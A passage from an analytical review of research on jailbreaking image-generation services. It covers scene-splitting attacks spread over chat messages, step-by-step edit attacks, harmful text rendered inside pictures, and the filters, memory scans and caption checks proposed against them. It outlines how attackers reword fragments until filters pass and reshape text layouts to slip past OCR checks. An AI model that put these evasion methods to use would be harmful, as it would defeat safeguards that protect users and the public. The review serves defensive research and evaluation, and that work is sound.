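All of these results come from full-history memory, VisionFlow's default. That memory only joins the messages together, so no language model in the service had to rewrite anything. The image model received much the same kind of text as in a single-prompt scene-splitting attack, but the text filter had seen it only in pieces. The 32.3% therefore measures the danger of combining messages after checking them. The results for summaries show what a language model adds.

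### Does better memory make a service easier to attack?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a memory that captures users' intentions more accurately makes jailbreaks easier, because it also captures malicious intentions more accurately. They report that the Inception attack succeeded on the first attempt for 40% of UnsafeDiff prompts when the system kept the full conversation history, and for 30% when it kept summaries.

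The test used 30 prompts, so that is a difference of three prompts. The 40% figure also conflicts with the paper's main results, which give 28.7% for what appears to be the same test. If 28.7% is correct, summaries did slightly better than full history even on first attempts.

They clearly didn't do worse when the researchers sent the finished sequences of messages again, with different random noise in the image model:

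| Memory | Re-use success, VBCDE | Re-use success, UnsafeDiff | Similarity to original prompt, UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 26.3% | 21.3% | 0.880 |
| Summary | 28.0% | 25.7% | 0.755 |
| Retrieval | 18.7% | 18.0% | 0.801 |

On UnsafeDiff, the memory that kept the least of the original meaning, as measured by the similarity scores in the last column, had the highest success rate. This is not what we would expect if more accurate memories were easier to exploit. Summaries had slightly higher success rates than full history on both sets of prompts, but the differences could be due to chance. Retrieval had the lowest success rates on both, probably because it can leave out part of the scene.

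So the paper supports the claim that this kind of attack fails more often if the memory drops some of the attack's pieces, but it doesn't establish that full history is more dangerous than a summary.

A summary might work well for an attacker despite losing some meaning. Full history gives the image model a series of separate requests, some of which may repeat or modify earlier ones. A summariser turns them into one connected description, the sort of text that image models follow best. It might lose a detail of the forbidden scene but make the rest clearer. In the re-use test, pictures drawn from summaries matched the original forbidden prompts slightly better than those drawn from full history, but with the filters off, pictures drawn from full history matched the UnsafeDiff prompts better. The evidence is too mixed to settle whether the service's language model helped the attacker or simply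 didn't hinder the attack.

### Attacks on three commercial products

Zhao and colleagues also tried the attack on three chat services. They prepared the messages on VisionFlow and then sent them to each service, without knowing what safeguards it had.

| Label in the paper | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Chain-of-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 with ChatGPT 5 | 48.0% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Imagen with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
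| Aurora with Grok 3 | 56.7% | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Oddly, Inception did better on the unfamiliar products than on VisionFlow, where the researchers had prepared it, and so did the other two attacks. The products may have had weaker filters, or better image models that drew the intended scene more often. The researchers may also have sent only the sequences that had already worked on VisionFlow, but they don't say. If they did, 48.0% of the successful sequences from VBCDE would represent about 16% of the original prompts.

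The labels are also doubtful. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), GPT-4o's own image generation became the default in ChatGPT on March 25, 2025, and DALL·E stayed available only through a separate DALL·E GPT. GPT-5 came out that August. Unless the researchers deliberately opened the DALL·E GPT, their ChatGPT pictures probably didn't come from DALL·E 3. The mistake would have been easy to make during the launch. The software developer Willison observed in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that ChatGPT then gave no visible sign of which model had drawn a picture, though it later added a note to those from DALL·E.

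The Gemini label could be right if the test took place early enough. Google's *Release notes* list Imagen 4 as the Gemini app's new image generator on May 20, 2025, and another image generation and editing model on August 26. SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model with photo editing* (2025) gives the second model's name as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is easy to confuse with the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini at about the same time, they had less than three weeks, from GPT-5's release to August 26, in which Imagen could still have been the app's newest generator.

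Even then, Imagen may not have handled the whole conversation. *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025) mentions that the Gemini app had offered built-in image editing since earlier that year, so a request to change an existing picture could have gone to that editor instead.

Aurora is the most plausible of the three labels. It became Grok's image model in December 2024, according to xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), and the paper's authors looked up its web page in July 2025. xAI now promotes a newer product, Grok Imagine, instead.

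All three commercial services returned the forbidden pictures, so they were vulnerable to a scene spread over a conversation. The uncertainty about the labels doesn't change that, but it does mean the results can't show that a prompt rewriter was responsible. GPT-4o's image generation can draw on the text and pictures already in the chat, so a language model may not have written a separate summary or a revised prompt of the kind that DALL·E 3 received.

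### A request spread over edits

An attacker can also start with a permitted picture and ask for changes to it. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested this on four chat services in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (2024; published in *Findings of ACL 2025*). At the birthday service, an attacker might start with a picture of a picnic and then ask the service to replace the sandwiches with a cake and candles.

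The DALL·E 3 system card describes users controlling the picture through detailed prompts instead of editing it directly. When a user of this older OpenAI service asked for a change, ChatGPT therefore had to write a new prompt describing both the old picture and the edit. If it did so faithfully, the new prompt described the complete forbidden picture, even though neither of the user's messages had.

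Wang and colleagues label their OpenAI services GPT-4V and GPT-4o. Both probably used DALL·E 3, since GPT-4o didn't get its own image generation until March 2025, after the study first appeared. The paper names DALL·E 2 as GPT-4o's image model, but this is probably a mistake. The likely use of DALL·E 3 makes the study better evidence about prompt rewriters than the commercial tests of Inception, although the study doesn't include the revised prompts that would confirm this.

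The researchers collected 150 requests, covering nine kinds of harmful content, that all four services refused when asked directly. They turned these into 1,070 two-step sequences, most of which a language model wrote. Three people judged the results, and an attempt counted as successful if the service complied and the picture was harmful.

| Service | Share of sequences that worked | Success per request, sample of 50 | Best other method, same sample |
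|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% | 8% |

The comparison in the last two columns is biased towards the new attack. The attack used about seven sequences per request on average, and the third column seems to count a request as successful if any of them worked. The other methods, such as asking the model to play a role, apparently had one wording each. The second column better estimates the success rate of a single attempt, and its figures are still much higher than those for the other methods.

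Only 19.3% of the sequences dealt purely with pictures, and the rest involved slogans that the service had to print in the image. A two-step attack on a slogan tests whether a service will finish a sentence that it would have refused to write all at once. This is a real weakness, but it differs from assembling a forbidden scene, so the rates can't be compared directly with Inception's.

The results for edits to pictures are more relevant here, though some of these edits added a picture to a slogan. The edits succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 52% on GPT-4V, but only 22% on Gemini 1.5 and 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compared with the attack in general, they worked better on GPT-4o, about as well on GPT-4V, and considerably less well on Google's services. The study can't show whether the language models, the image models or the filters caused these differences.

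Wang and colleagues also rewrote 50 failed two-step attempts with three, four or five steps. The success rate rose with each extra step, as expected from the threshold argument. But some of the rise could come from trying again, because these services don't always give the same answer twice. Wang and colleagues don't report repeating the two-step versions, which would have shown how much.

The services could often detect the forbidden result when told to check for it. When the researchers instructed the models to decide whether an image would be safe before generating it, the models blocked at least 90% of a sample of 40 sequences that had worked on all four services. The language model had access to the whole request in these cases, but by default it seems to have evaluated each edit separately.

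## Generators with the language model built in

The attacks described so far depend on one model passing text to another. In March 2025, OpenAI began using ChatGPT's chat model itself to generate images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o, so it can use all of the chat model's knowledge.

With separate models, the picture is M(R(x)), and R(x) is text that a check can examine. A single model can interpret the request, add detail and draw in one computation, so the picture is M(x). The model may still add things the user never mentioned, but it doesn't have to write them down first. In the earlier example of the girl turning six, a post-rewrite check might catch the cake in a separate rewriter's text, but with a single model the cake might first appear in the picture.

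### Which products rewrite and which reason first

Current products mix the two designs. OpenAI's chat models still revise prompts, so a request can pass through a rewriter and then reach an image model that interprets it again. The thinking mode in Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reasons before generating and can search the web and plan several pictures from one prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, Google's Nano Banana Pro also "thinks" before it draws. Google's older Imagen models on Google Cloud instead have a separate rewriter. It is unclear which design xAI's Grok Imagine uses.

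Web search gives the service another source of detail. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the built-in knowledge of Images 2.0 ends in December 2025, so the model has to search for anything more recent. A picture can therefore include material that neither the user nor the model wrote. A web page could also contain a planted command like those discussed earlier. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 doesn't mention this risk.

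OpenAI describes three checks in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. The first evaluates the request before it reaches the image model, using classifiers in version 2.0 and a language model in version 2.5. The second uses a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. This model reads all the text and pictures that go into the image tool and can stop the image from being generated. In the third, the same model checks the finished picture. For version 2.5, OpenAI also mentions analyzing uploaded pictures together with the prompt to catch malicious edits.

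If a chat model revises the prompt, the image tool's input includes the revised version, so the second check would run after the rewrite. Zhao and colleagues' simulated service had no check at that point. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this check also reads the earlier conversation. The newest version, Images 2.6, came out on November 4, 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a separate card for it. The figures below are for its two predecessors.

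### Reasoning helped less than the first figures suggest

In OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0, the thinking mode produced rule-breaking pictures less than a third as often as the ordinary mode before any blocking. Once OpenAI counted what its checks would have caught, the two modes let through almost the same share of forbidden pictures. The test is therefore not strong evidence that a language model working on the request makes a generator safer.

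For every 1,000 adversarial attempts in the ordinary mode, the model drew about 220 forbidden pictures, and the checks caught 96.1% of them, letting 9 through. In the thinking mode, it drew 67, and the checks caught only 87.5%, letting 8 through. If the checks had caught 96.1% in the thinking mode too, fewer than 3 would have got through.

The text check fell the most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the picture check fell from 87.3% to 76.9%. Much of this is probably a selection effect. OpenAI trained the thinking model to make harmful requests safe, and it presumably did so most often when the harm was obvious, so the requests it missed would be ones that other safety models also struggle to detect. Two safeguards that miss the same requests protect less than their separate success rates suggest.

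Another possible explanation is that the thinking model added some of the harmful content. If the text check covered only the user's request, it would have missed a forbidden detail that came from the model's reasoning or from a web page. OpenAI doesn't report what the text check covered in this mode and doesn't compare the requests with the finished pictures, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

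A later test compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 as a baseline. Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.09% and 1.41% for the two new models. The differences in this final rate were not statistically significant, overall or in any category.

### Models that understand more can draw more

OpenAI's figures come from a model with safety training. Leng and colleagues studied how better understanding affects open models without external safeguards. Two of their seven generators were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise. The other five were multimodal models that both interpret the prompt and generate the image: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

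The 1,184 harmful prompts included 500 posts from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica (a site for sharing AI pictures) and 220 from I2P. The remaining 60 were 30 short prompts built from a template and 30 longer versions that the researchers wrote by hand. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 82,880. The researchers then counted the unsafe ones with OpenAI's moderation tool, whose labels had matched those of human reviewers on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

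The long prompts are the English ones from the earlier comparison with Chinese. Janus Pro produced unsafe pictures from them more than twice as often as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large or its faster Turbo version. TokenFlow had the lowest unsafe rate of the five multimodal models, 30.0%. That is two percentage points higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the difference for Janus Pro is far too big to be.

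Leng and colleagues think the diffusion models looked safer because they often failed to draw anything recognisable. To test this, they wrote harmless counterparts to 50 of the 4chan prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled pictures for 80.0% of the harmful prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, and Turbo for about 66% of each. No multimodal model exceeded 5.5%. Since the harmless versions failed nearly as often, the harmful words can't have been the main cause. The moderation tool marked 99.4% of the garbled pictures from harmful prompts as safe.

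In a version of the test with an added image filter, 2.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures for the 4chan prompts were unsafe, compared with 14.7% for Janus and 10.0% for Janus Pro. Garbling could explain much of this difference. By a rough calculation, if only a fifth of the Stable Diffusion pictures were intact, about 13.5% of the intact ones were unsafe, which is close to the rates for the other two models. The same calculation gives only 4% for Turbo, so garbling doesn't explain the whole gap. It also assumes that the 50 prompts were typical, although the researchers chose them for their complex language.

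The contrast between the two kinds of model is less clear with the researchers' second-best classifier. By its count, Janus scored lower than both versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the long prompts. Another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, produced unsafe pictures for 49.0% of the short template prompts, compared with 39.0% for Janus. This classifier agreed with people only 73.5% of the time, so its scores deserve less weight. Still, they suggest that the risk of unsafe pictures depends on how well a model understands the prompt, regardless of its type.

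Leng and colleagues also argue that better understanding lets a model draw vague or coded requests. Their example is a crude figure of speech for a run-down place. The diffusion models drew the words or took them literally, while Janus and VILA-U drew filthy, decaying surroundings. This is a single example, and a picture of a dirty building breaks few rules, but the mechanism is plausible. If someone asked the birthday service for "the day she has been counting down to since last year", the request would pass a word list, and a weak model might draw a calendar and a stronger one a party.

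### Does the language model make prompts more toxic?

Leng and colleagues also considered whether the scores were higher because the language part of a multimodal model rewrites a prompt with added toxic detail before the model draws it. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the 30 long prompts, then scored the rewritten prompts with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They left out TokenFlow and VILA-U, which can't write text in their image-generation mode.

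| Text | Average toxicity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original long prompts | 0.368 | |
| Rephrased by Bagel | 0.247 | −33% |
| Rephrased by Janus | 0.210 | −43% |
| Rephrased by Janus Pro | 0.117 | −68% |

All three models made the prompts milder, as the DALL·E 3 rewriter had done, and the researchers concluded that their conjecture was unlikely to hold. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether a language model makes harmful requests worse, and its result is evidence against the idea that rewriting generally adds toxicity.

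The rephrasing test is weaker evidence about the pictures. Janus Pro softened the text most when asked to rephrase the prompts, yet it had the highest rate of unsafe pictures on the original prompts. Either it expands prompts differently when generating pictures, or the milder wording did little to change the scene. The researchers didn't have the models draw from the rephrased prompts, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

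The prompts were also already explicit, because the researchers had written harmful details into them, so a rewriter was more likely to tone them down than to add to them. The first section describes a different danger, in which a rewriter supplies the harmful part of a scene that the user only hinted at. A test for that would start with prompts that score close to zero and check whether rewriting raises any of their scores.

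### Harmful text that the generator writes itself

A service most clearly supplies the harmful detail itself when the image contains writing. Recent image models can fill a picture with readable paragraphs, and a built-in language model can compose the text. Suppose the birthday service also bans written plans for birthday parties. A user asks for a picture of a parent's note about Saturday, without dictating the words. The model has to write the note itself, and may produce a timetable with cake at three and candles at half past three.

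This closely resembles rewriting. The request leaves something out, and the service's own language model fills it in with content that the input filter never checked. However, a rewriter's additions exist as plain text before image generation starts, while these may exist only as shapes in the image.

In its own testing of Images 2.0, OpenAI tried prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI applied a special biological-risk policy to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. To test Images 2.5, OpenAI gave the model questions from its language-model evaluations, had it write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. The two new models stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high biological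 and cyber risk, but OpenAI kept the precautions.

Two teams have attacked this ability in commercial products. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested seven image models in *Reading Between the Pixels*, and Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested four in *TY=>0*. Both used harmful requests from collections designed for testing chatbots. An attempt succeeded if the service returned a picture and a language model judged that the text in the picture gave a harmful answer. The table compares the attacks with undisguised requests, using 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct for the first study and AdvBench for the second.

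| Image model | Study | Plain request | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | Ying and colleagues | 19% | 53% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Ying and colleagues | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Ying and colleagues | 24% | 62% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Ying and colleagues | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen-Image | Ying and colleagues | 25% | 71% |
| Seedream 4.5 | Ying and colleagues | 28% | 77% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Ying and colleagues | 27% | 91% |
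| GPT-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 0% | 95% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Xie and colleagues | 12% | 96% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | Xie and colleagues | 10% | 93% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | Xie and colleagues | 29% | 91% |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the studies used different requests and judges. Both attacks revise a prompt when it fails, so the last column doesn't give the success rate of a single attempt. Human reviewers agreed with the automated judge on 92.5% of a sample in the first study and more than 95% in the second.

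The 95% success rate against GPT-Image-2 is far higher than in OpenAI's own tests, where about 1% or 2% of adversarial prompts led to a forbidden picture. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts across many kinds of forbidden content, whereas Xie and colleagues kept adjusting each prompt until it worked, and looked only for harmful writing. The API may also have different safeguards from ChatGPT.

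Models that can write also seem to have some of the weaknesses of chatbots. In Xie's tests on AdvBench, AutoDAN-Turbo, an older attack designed for chatbots, succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 24% for Inception, the multi-message attack on image services. But another attack designed for image generators reached 61%, and in Ying's tests the chatbot attacks did only slightly better than the others.

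#### Who wrote the harmful words?

Both teams describe the harmful text as the image model's own work, and Ying and colleagues include this in their definition of the attack. Neither team measured how much of the text was already in the prompt. In both studies the attacker used a capable language model to write the prompts, and that model could have supplied some of the details.

The attack succeeded on Qwen-Image 71% of the time, even though Qwen-Image uses its language model to encode the prompt, which involves no writing. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the generator wrote the harmful text. The prompts may have carried more of the harmful content than the definition implies, or a separate rewriter behind the official API may have written the text. The generator itself could more plausibly have written it in Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on its language model Gemini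 3 Pro. Comparing each prompt with the words in its picture would show how much the service added.

Xie and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of asking for a picture instead of text by sending 400 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in both forms. The model's compliance rate was on average 43.8 percentage points higher when asked for a picture. But a picture that merely displayed the request could apparently count as compliance. Copying out a harmful question is much less serious than answering it, so part of the gap may come from that difference. OpenAI's expert review is better evidence that an image model can supply dangerous knowledge, even though it found only a few cases.

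#### Defences against written harm

Ying and colleagues tried eight existing filters and detectors, and most did poorly against both attacks because the prompts sounded harmless and the pictures showed ordinary scenes. Llama Guard 2, which classifies text, lowered the success rate on Qwen-Image only from 71% to 69%. LlavaGuard, which examines pictures, lowered it on Nano Banana Pro from 68% to 65%.

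They then built their own guard, which uses Gemini 3 Flash to check the prompt for a hidden purpose before image generation starts. It blocked 64 of 100 attack prompts and wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless ones. This is a clear improvement with few false alarms, but 36 attacks still got through. The guard reads only the prompt, so it has to predict what the image model will write.

Xie and colleagues tested a check in which one program extracted the visible text from the finished picture and a safety classifier judged it. When the text had an ordinary layout, only 9% of the attack pictures got past this check. In the same study, two filters that look for harmful scenes let through 95% and 78% of the attack pictures. But attackers could change the layout to confuse the text-reading program while keeping the words readable to people. The most effective change raised the bypass rate to 81%.

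The text extractor was probably the weak part, since the classifier did well whenever it received the right words. A multimodal monitor like OpenAI's might read unusual layouts better. Xie and colleagues didn't test one separately, but the attack on GPT-Image-2 succeeded despite whatever filters OpenAI was running on its API.

### Unsafe pictures from prompts that pass the text check

A generator might also add harmful detail to a scene when the prompt looks innocent. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, searched for such prompts, starting with 30 safe prompts for each of 11 kinds of harmful content. A language model then revised each prompt over 20 rounds, using a second model's comments on the pictures. An attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation tool passed the prompt but an automated judge found at least one of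 three pictures harmful.

The researchers also asked three people to assess a sample of 220 prompts and pictures for each image model. These reviewers counted an attack as successful only if the prompt looked harmless and the picture looked harmful.

| Image model | Success, automated judge | Success, majority of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.5% | 15.0% |
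| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 12.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 11.0% |

The automated judge rated the two safety-trained models about half as vulnerable as the others, but the human reviewers found no such advantage. All three reviewers agreed on a success in at most 3% of cases, and Google's SafeSearch, a stricter automated judge, found harm in fewer than 2%. The rate varies so much between judges that none of these figures is a firm estimate of how often innocent prompts lead to harmful pictures.

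Many of the prompts weren't innocent, either. One series began with a parent using picture books to explain a visit to the doctor, and within a few rounds the prompts openly described blood and mutilation. That part of the study still counted them as safe because a commercial Stable Diffusion service accepted them. An image model that shows blood because the prompt mentions it hasn't added anything, so the example is better evidence about the service's text filter than about the model.

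The study therefore can't show that the harmful pictures came from the service expanding the prompts. Ma and colleagues describe no rewriter in front of the four open models, and the language model that made the prompts more harmful belonged to the attacker. They include example pictures from DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 but give no success rates for either. The results are more useful as a baseline, because even with no sign of a rewriter, a majority of reviewers found a harmful picture from a harmless-looking prompt in 11% to 15% of the sampled cases. To attribute such pictures to a rewriter, a study would need to show a higher rate with the rewriter than without it.

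## Where to put the safety check

A service can check the user's request, the revised prompt, the text encoder's output or the finished picture. The most direct comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested Inception, their attack that spreads a scene over several messages, against 16 filter arrangements on their simulated service.

| Filters switched on | Arrangements tested | Average attack success | Lowest and highest |
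|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3 | 45.3% | 40.0% to 48.7% |
| Picture only | 6 | 34.6% | 22.7% to 42.3% |
| Text and picture | 7 | 33.6% | 28.7% to 43.7% |

Image filters did better than text filters because Inception splits a scene into pieces that each pass a text filter, but the generated image shows the whole scene.

Adding a text filter to a picture filter improves protection by about three percentage points when each pair is compared with its own picture filter alone. The group averages differ by only one point, but the two groups contain different picture filters. The three-point gain is uncertain because the figures seem to come from the 30 UnsafeDiff prompts. One pair even let more attacks through than its picture filter alone (43.7% against 36.0%), although an extra filter shouldn't help an attacker.

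The choice of image filter mattered more than the number of filters. With LlavaGuard alone, the Inception attack succeeded 22.7% of the time, less often than with any pair of filters. But LlavaGuard did little to stop attacks that put harmful text in images.

In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, adding a text check cut the number of forbidden pictures that got through from 87 to 27. Against Inception, adding OpenAI's public text filter to its picture filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 30.7% to 28.7%. The text filter probably helped less there because Inception keeps splitting and rewording each message until the filter accepts it.

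### Before the rewrite

Unlike every later check, an input filter reads the user's own words before the rewriter can tone them down. It also needs the least computation. When Villa and colleagues sent DALL·E 2 a set of banned words, it refused each one within a quarter of a second. Misspelled versions got past the word list, but a slower check behind it stopped them.

DALL·E 3 took longer to refuse. Most refusals came within five seconds, and a small second group came at about 12.5 seconds, probably from the output filter. By then the service had already used the compute to generate an image that nobody would receive.

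An input filter still misses what the rewriter adds and, if it reads only the newest message, what came before.

### Scanning the combined memory

The natural defense against Inception is to check the messages after the service has combined them. Zhao and colleagues placed a scanner between the memory and the image model. Depending on the kind of memory, the scanner runs OpenAI's moderation tool on the full history, the summary or the retrieved messages. If the tool flags that text, the service rejects the newest request.

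Although the scanner targets the weakness that Inception exploits, adding it to the usual two filters only modestly reduced the attack's success rate, from 32.3% to 27.7% on VBCDE and from 28.7% to 21.3% on UnsafeDiff. The attacker also needed one or two more requests per scene.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that joining the pieces of a request doesn't undo the splitting. Suppose someone asks the birthday service for a round, iced shape on a table, and two messages later for six small flames above it. An image model might well draw a cake with candles, but the memory contains only shapes and flames, so the word "cake" doesn't appear even after the pieces are joined.

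The scanner also used the same kind of tool that had approved every message. Moving a classifier to a better position gives it more text but doesn't make it better at predicting what a scene would look like. When the scanner rejects a message, Inception splits the message further, as it does after any other rejection.

A more capable model may be much better at checking prompts. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, studied hateful stories told over two to five pictures, each of which looks harmless alone. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, read all the user's prompts so far before each new picture. It stopped 97.3% of 110 hateful stories and 1.8% of 110 similar harmless ones the researchers had written.

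These results suggest that a memory scan should use a model that can infer what the messages mean together. They aren't directly comparable with Inception's, because the stories were fixed in advance, while Inception's attacker reworks whatever the service refuses, and a story told in ordinary sentences is easier to follow than a list of fragments.

Such a scan needs an extra model call for every message. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a false alarm rate of 1.8% would wrongly block 72 million. The real number should be far lower, because few ordinary requests look like hateful stories, but the study has no sample of everyday conversations from which to estimate it.

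### Why perplexity flagged ordinary users

Zhao and colleagues also tried to detect the splitting itself. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a language model assigned each word in a text a probability of 1 in 100, the text would have a perplexity of 100. Joined fragments read less smoothly than a normal sentence, so their perplexity should be higher. A service could reject any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

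But honest users also build up pictures in fragments. Zhao and colleagues split harmless prompts the same way as the attack prompts and compared the two. At a threshold of 400, the detector flagged harmless conversations about as often as harmful ones, or more often. At 1,000, it flagged harmful conversations somewhat more often than harmless ones, but missed over 80% of the harmful ones.

The "ordinary users" in this test were simulated, and splitting their prompts with Inception's own method was bound to make them resemble the attack. Real users might write more fluently, so the test doesn't give a realistic false alarm rate. It does show that perplexity responds to how someone writes, and people can also write harmless prompts in fragments, such as a request for a picture of a birthday party or a picnic.

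### At the text encoder

A check on the encoder's output uses the same numbers as the image model, so it can't rely on a different interpretation of the prompt. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) built one for Stable Diffusion in *SafeGuider*. They found that the numbers for the marker at the end of a prompt summarise the whole prompt, and that these numbers form separate clusters for harmless and adversarial prompts. A small neural network uses them to classify new prompts as safe or unsafe.

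The highest attack success rate against the network in the tests was 5.48%, while rates against commercial text filters ranged from 2.06% to 99.16%. These rates measure how well the network recognises attack prompts, so they are closer to bypass rates. The attacks either replaced explicit words or inserted odd symbols, and neither depends on a rewriter.

In principle, an encoder check should also help with negated requests, but SafeGuider's published attack results don't cover them. The check also depends on one encoder's clusters, so a company that changed its encoder would probably have to retrain the check.

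### Checking the picture through a caption

Text classifiers are generally better developed than image classifiers, so Zhao and colleagues tried having a model caption the finished image and checking the caption with OpenAI's text moderation tool.

| Defence | Success on VBCDE | Success on UnsafeDiff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and picture filters | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Caption check in place of the picture filter | 41.7% | 36.0% |
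| Caption check added to both filters | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Memory scan added to both filters | 27.7% | 21.3% |

With only OpenAI's text filter, Inception succeeded on 47.3% of what appears to be the same UnsafeDiff set. The caption check in the second row therefore stopped some pictures, but fewer than the filter it replaced, perhaps because a caption leaves out details. A caption that mentions children at a garden table but not the candles contains nothing for the text filter to flag.

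Zhao and colleagues call the memory scan the most effective of these defences. That holds for UnsafeDiff, but the added caption check did slightly better on VBCDE. They don't report testing the two defences together.

Leng and colleagues had more success with descriptions. They joined the pictures of each story into one image and had Gemini, a general-purpose model, describe the story and then judge the description. The description was meant to show how the pictures relate. The share of hateful stories Gemini caught rose from 66.7% to 80.2%, and false alarms fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. Standard filters did badly on the same joined images, with OpenAI's moderation tool catching 7.3% of the hateful stories and LlavaGuard none.

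### The countermeasures proposed for DALL·E

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures. They made a feasibility check of one and didn't test the other five.

The defence they examined hides response times, which had let them work out the order of DALL·E's checks. Adding a random delay doesn't help much, because an attacker can repeat a request and note the fastest refusal. They propose instead to delay each refusal until it has taken as long as a randomly chosen successful request. Standard probability distributions fitted the recorded times well enough to make this practical, but nobody attacked a service that used it. Honest users would wait up to about 15 seconds to learn that the service had refused their request.

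A second proposal is to remember refused requests for a while and refuse them again automatically. Resending the same text would then no longer improve an attacker's chances. But changing a word would get around an exact match, and Inception already changes every message that the service refuses. A mistaken refusal would also last until the record expired.

They also recommend translating requests into a widely used language before checking them. DALL·E 3's rewriter already translated requests, so translating them earlier would have helped mainly by letting the rewriter read them in a language it had more safety training in when deciding whether to refuse. A service like GPT-Image-1.5, which often keeps the revised prompt in the user's language, could translate a copy for its checks. But translations from rare languages are the most likely to be wrong, so it would be sensible to check the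 original as well.

Another suggestion is to use the same checks in every product. In the researchers' comparison of the two DALL·E systems, the combined checks would have refused 37 of the 84 prompts, against 26 for DALL·E 2 alone and 29 for DALL·E 3 alone. The drawback is that any method that gets past a shared check would work on every product that uses it. Inception's messages, prepared against OpenAI's public tools, also worked on other companies' products.

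Villa and colleagues go further by recommending that companies adopt public safeguards that many people have tested, although they also show that attackers can query such tools separately. Public testing may still be worth that risk, since keeping DALL·E's filters secret didn't stop three researchers from mapping them. Villa and colleagues also propose sending the user's browser only the information it needs, which is good practice given the leak they found in ChatGPT.

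None of the six deals with negated requests.

### Should users see the revised prompt?

The most contentious proposal is to hide revised prompts. The API would stop returning them. In a chat, the service would delete the revised prompt from the language model's context once the image model had used it, so that the language model couldn't repeat it even if jailbroken. If the user later asked for a variation, the service would restore the revised prompt only while the language model wrote the new one.

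Hiding the revised prompts would have closed the route the researchers used to extract the rewriter's rules from the programming interface. It would also make softening harder to study and exploit. But it would probably not have lowered Inception's success rate at all, because the attacker needs only the pictures and the refusals. A scene-splitting prompt doesn't require the revised prompts either.

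Users would lose a good deal without the revised prompt. It showed the person who asked for a simple sunflower where the extra clouds had come from. Developers use it to correct their own prompts, and outside researchers need it to measure what the rewriter does. Villa and colleagues could not have calculated their softening figures without it.

Hiding every revised prompt seems unnecessary, because blocking only those that closely match the rewriter's instructions would address the leak and leave ordinary revisions visible.

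### VALOR and SPOT

Some researchers have built rewriters whose main job is safety. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2026), describe one called VALOR. (Its lead author isn't the Zhao of the Inception study.)

VALOR first checks for banned words and for phrases similar to known harmful ones. It then checks for pairs of things that are acceptable separately but not together, such as a solemn place and an indecent act. A grammar parser detects negating words attached to something forbidden, which addresses the gap in Villa and colleagues' list. Only prompts that fail one of these tests go to a language model for rewriting. A filter checks the finished picture, and if it finds a problem, VALOR has the generator make a safe illustration instead.

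With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7% on a set of sexual prompts and from 83.2% to 99.6% on 4chan posts. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

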